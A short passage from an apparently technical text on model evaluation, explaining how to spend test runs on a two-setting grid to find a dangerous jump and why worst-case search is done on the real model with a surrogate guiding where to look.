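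If an evaluator suspects a jump, it is safer to spend runs on finding it than to rely on any kernel. On a grid with six values for each of two settings, six runs along the diagonal include every value of both settings once, while six random runs miss any particular value 30% of the time. The diagonal runs would reveal a setting whose sixth value is dangerous at every value of the other setting, but they test only six of the 36 pairs, so they could miss a failure that needs one particular pair. To find the worst case, an evaluator has to search on the real model, as an attacker would, and can use the surrogate to choose where to look first.
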